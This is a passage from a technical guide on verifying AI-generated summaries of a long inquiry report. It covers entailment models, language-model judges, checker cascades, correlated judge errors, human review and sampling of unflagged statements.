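| Language-model judge with the whole report | Flag, and clear routine statements with a confirmed quotation | Everything else, and every serious accusation | Claims that fit the report but have no support in it |
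| Person | Clear, correct or delete | Nothing | Passages overlooked or misread |

The name search finds no Moss in the report, so it marks S2 for a person to read. The search isn't allowed to clear anything, because finding a name in the report doesn't show that the summary is right about what that person did.

The entailment model finds Price's order at 04:10, which contradicts S4, and sends the order and S4 to a person. It may clear a statement only if it gives a probability of support above 0.99 and the supporting passage also contains every name, date and number in the statement. The passage about the January meeting might otherwise clear S3, but it does not mention 8 March, so S3 goes on to the judge. This double condition is untested, but a program can apply it with very little computation. Some true statements will fail it, for instance because the report has "the following morning"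 instead of a date, and these also go on to the judge.

A high probability alone does not make a verdict safe to accept. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, the entailment model's verdicts with a probability above 0.99 were right 98.5 per cent of the time on general claims but only 90.1 per cent on scientific ones. When used as a first step before the language model, it settled about 40 per cent of the general claims. The combined system scored 0.940, against 0.933 for the language model alone, so skipping the language model on those claims did not reduce overall accuracy in that test.

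The judge then reads the whole report for the remaining statements. It can clear S1 by quoting Adeyemi's letter, if a text search confirms the quotation. A person should read S3 whatever the verdict, because its accusation is so serious. A summary usually contains few statements this serious, so this exception adds little work.

*VeriTrail* traces each claim back through the intermediate texts from which a model produced its answer, and stops early after a set number of consecutive "Not Fully Supported" verdicts. This is fairly safe if a person then examines the claim. It is riskier to stop at the first passage that seems to support a claim, because nobody will check the claim further.

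In the example with 1,000 statements, suppose the entailment model clears 600 supported statements and one invention. With 80 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the judge then flags about 15 of the other 19 inventions and 19 of the 380 remaining supported statements. A person would read 34 statements instead of 65, and the office would miss one more invention. This estimate is favourable because it assumes the judge's usual false-alarm rate, although the entailment model has cleared the easy statements and left the hard ones. If all 49 of the judge's usual false alarms are among the hard ones, the person still has to read 64 statements.

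### What happens when two checkers work together

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested a sequence of this kind on 495 claims with short evidence. The first checker, Jev, returns a verdict and a probability but no text, and costs about 5 cents per 1,000 claims. The second, GPT-6 Astra, costs $8.93 per 1,000. Their balanced accuracies were almost the same (73.3 and 73.8 per cent), but Jev passed 23.2 per cent of the unsupported claims and Astra passed 14.1 per cent.

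In the sequence, Jev's confident verdicts were final, and Astra judged the other 30 per cent of claims. This saved money, at $2.92 per 1,000 claims, but missed more errors, passing 19.2 per cent of the unsupported claims. Sending Astra a similar share of claims chosen at random gave nearly the same balanced accuracy (73.4 per cent, against 74.0 for the sequence), a difference well within chance. Jev's confidence evidently did not predict its mistakes very well. Both researchers work for a company that sells claim verification, though they published results unfavourable to the cheaper system.

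Their counts also show what would happen if both checkers judged every claim:

| Rule | Unsupported claims passed | Supported claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 23.2% | 18.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 14.1% | 26.6% |
| Flag if either checker flags | 12.1% | 30.6% |
| Flag only if both flag | 25.3% | 14.1% |

Both checkers passed 12.1 per cent of the unsupported claims, compared with about 3 per cent if their mistakes had been independent, because they tended to be wrong about the same claims. Adding Jev to Astra therefore caught few additional errors, and it caused more false alarms. The overlap is an advantage when either checker can clear a claim, since 25.3 per cent of the unsupported claims get through instead of the 34 per cent expected from independent mistakes. Some of the unsupported claims that a cheap first checker clears would have passed the second checker anyway.

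A sequence can also improve accuracy. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested cheap models similar to Jev on answers based on a supplied source. They let the most accurate one decide unless it was unsure, and then consulted another. This reached a balanced accuracy of 84.6 per cent, compared with 82.7 for the best single cheap model and for the much more expensive GPT-6 Sol. Majority voting did worse than the best single model, because two weaker models could outvote it. (Voting did not help in *LongNovel* either.)

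The single models that nearly tied in that study tended to make opposite errors. The best cheap model missed 31.5 per cent of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged 3.2 per cent of the sound answers, while GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9 per cent and wrongly flagged 28.8 per cent. For the dam report, a model like GPT-6 Sol is better for clearing statements, because it misses few errors. The other model's flags are more reliable, so they are a good place for a person to start reading.

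A second model can also recheck the first one's flags. In *MAM-AI* (2026), a detector called Lynx checked 2,989 answers from a medical assistant for nurses and midwives. Only 36 to 57 per cent of its flags were right, partly because it also flagged refusals and missing information. GPT-5 then reread every flagged answer and kept only the flags that marked contradictions or unsupported additions. This reduces the number of false alarms a person has to read, but it cannot catch errors that Lynx missed, and GPT-5 can wrongly dismiss a correct flag.

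*MAM-AI* argues that the two models share no blind spots with each other or with the assistant because they come from different model families. Other research makes that doubtful. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine models from seven families and asked whether the first sentence entailed the second, contradicted it or did neither. The number of independent votes to which a panel is equivalent is:

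effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the pairs, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. When the nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people, and the sample deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings.

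*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten judges provided as much evidence as about 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training did not eliminate the shared errors.

Combining different kinds of check seems more promising than adding another judge. Fabbri and colleagues found that question answering and entailment gave complementary signals, although combining them improved balanced accuracy by less than two points. A text search differs even more from these checks, because a quotation that isn't in the document won't match, however plausible it is. If three judges accept S3 but none can quote a passage containing the date, the missing quotation should count for more than their agreement.

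### Investigating a flag without rereading the report

The person at the end of the sequence does not have to read all 300 pages. The first thing to read is the quoted passage and at least the paragraphs before and after it, because an accurate quotation can come from a witness the inquiry did not believe or from a proposal nobody carried out. For S4, the text around the 04:10 order should show whether Price gave it and whether Adeyemi gave another.

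It is better to read the passage before the judge's explanation. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to check AI answers about short science articles, 30 per cent of which were wrong. Each person had the full article, three retrieved paragraphs or an explanation written by a language model:

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
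| Average time for a correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |

Ideally, people would have accepted 70 per cent of the answers. Judging by the figures, people shown an explanation accepted about 60 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 26 per cent for those shown the full article and 19 per cent for those shown the paragraphs. The explanations were a severe test because the prompt asked the model to justify every answer, right or wrong, although it sometimes disputed the answer instead.

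The paragraphs worked less well for answers that summarised several parts of an article. People judged these answers somewhat less accurately with the paragraphs than with the full text, though that difference could be due to chance, and they accepted fewer of them. A reviewer who rejects a broad statement because three passages do not cover it may delete something true, so such statements warrant a wider search.

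S3 has no supporting passage, so the reviewer has to look for one. It helps to search for every mention of Adeyemi and Price, including "the chief engineer", "the Mayor" and any misspellings, and list the pages where both appear. The reviewer should also search for every reference to 8 March, including indirect ones such as "the day before the evacuation", and check where each person was that day. A passage placing Price in another city would settle whether S3 is true. If these searches produce 40 pages, reading them takes an hour or two instead of several days.

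If the searches find nothing, the reviewer should delete S3. The searches could have missed a meeting described in unexpected words, but leaving out a true statement does much less harm here than publishing a false accusation. The reviewer should also delete S2, but S4 only needs Adeyemi's name replaced with Price's. The reviewer should make these changes by hand, or rerun the checks if a model makes them, because the model may introduce a new error.

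### Sampling the statements that nobody flagged

The office can estimate how many inventions the checker missed by comparing a random sample of unflagged statements with the source. Lawyers use the same method on documents that software has classified as irrelevant to a court case. The law firm Hunton calls this an *elusion test*.

In the example, 935 statements have no flag and four of them are invented. A random sample of 200 has a 38 per cent chance of containing none of the four. If the reviewer finds no inventions in the sample, the 935 could still include as many as 15, so the checker's recall could be anywhere from about 50 to 100 per cent.

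Larger samples help less than one might expect. In a worked example from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic disclosure, reviewers find three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078, which puts recall between 83 and 99 per cent. According to *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), even a sample of 2,400 documents cannot guarantee success, though it can reveal a major failure. An office that summarises similar reports every month can combine its samples if it keeps the same checker and settings. But a sample measures the checker's overall performance, so it cannot show that a particular summary is free of fabrications.

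It may also help to sample some parts of a summary more heavily. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, found that errors tend to gather near the end of long summaries. They had four models summarise documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, divided the summaries into fifths, and used an entailment model to score how well the source supported each fifth. These are results for long summaries of Wikipedia articles:

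| Summariser | Source tokens | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8,000 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 8,000 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7,000 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, merging partial summaries | 7,000 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Mistral was the exception among the four models. At six of the eight source lengths, the last fifth of its summaries scored at least as well as the average of the others. Yang and colleagues suggest that models pay more attention to their own earlier text, and less to the source, as a summary gets longer. Mistral showed less of this shift, which is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it.

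Part of the decline may come from the scoring, because summaries often end with general conclusions, and entailment models tend to give low scores to statements that draw on many passages. Human-written news summaries did not show the same decline, which suggests that summary structure is not the whole explanation, although news summaries may not end with conclusions.

Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, found a similar pattern when five models listed the main points of up to ten documents. Later points were generally less accurate, although accuracy rose over the first three because some lists opened with vague remarks. Most errors were points that were off topic or too general. In the news summaries Belem and colleagues examined by hand, fabrications made up at most 9 per cent of any model's errors, so the pattern is weak evidence about where invented events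 appear.

If the scores for Llama at 8,000 tokens reflect real errors, the last fifth of a summary contains about a quarter of its errors, rather than the fifth expected if they were spread evenly. That justifies reading somewhat more of the ending, but not ignoring the rest. For example, the office could sample 100 of the 187 unflagged statements in the last fifths of its summaries and 100 of the 748 elsewhere. Each invention found in the last fifths would represent about two inventions among the unflagged statements there, and each one found elsewhere would represent seven or eight.

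Yang and colleagues left out books because of their length, and merging partial summaries removed most of the decline in their test. A summary of the dam report merged from 25 partial summaries may therefore show little decline. An even sample of that summary is the better choice unless the office's own records show that errors are concentrated at the end.
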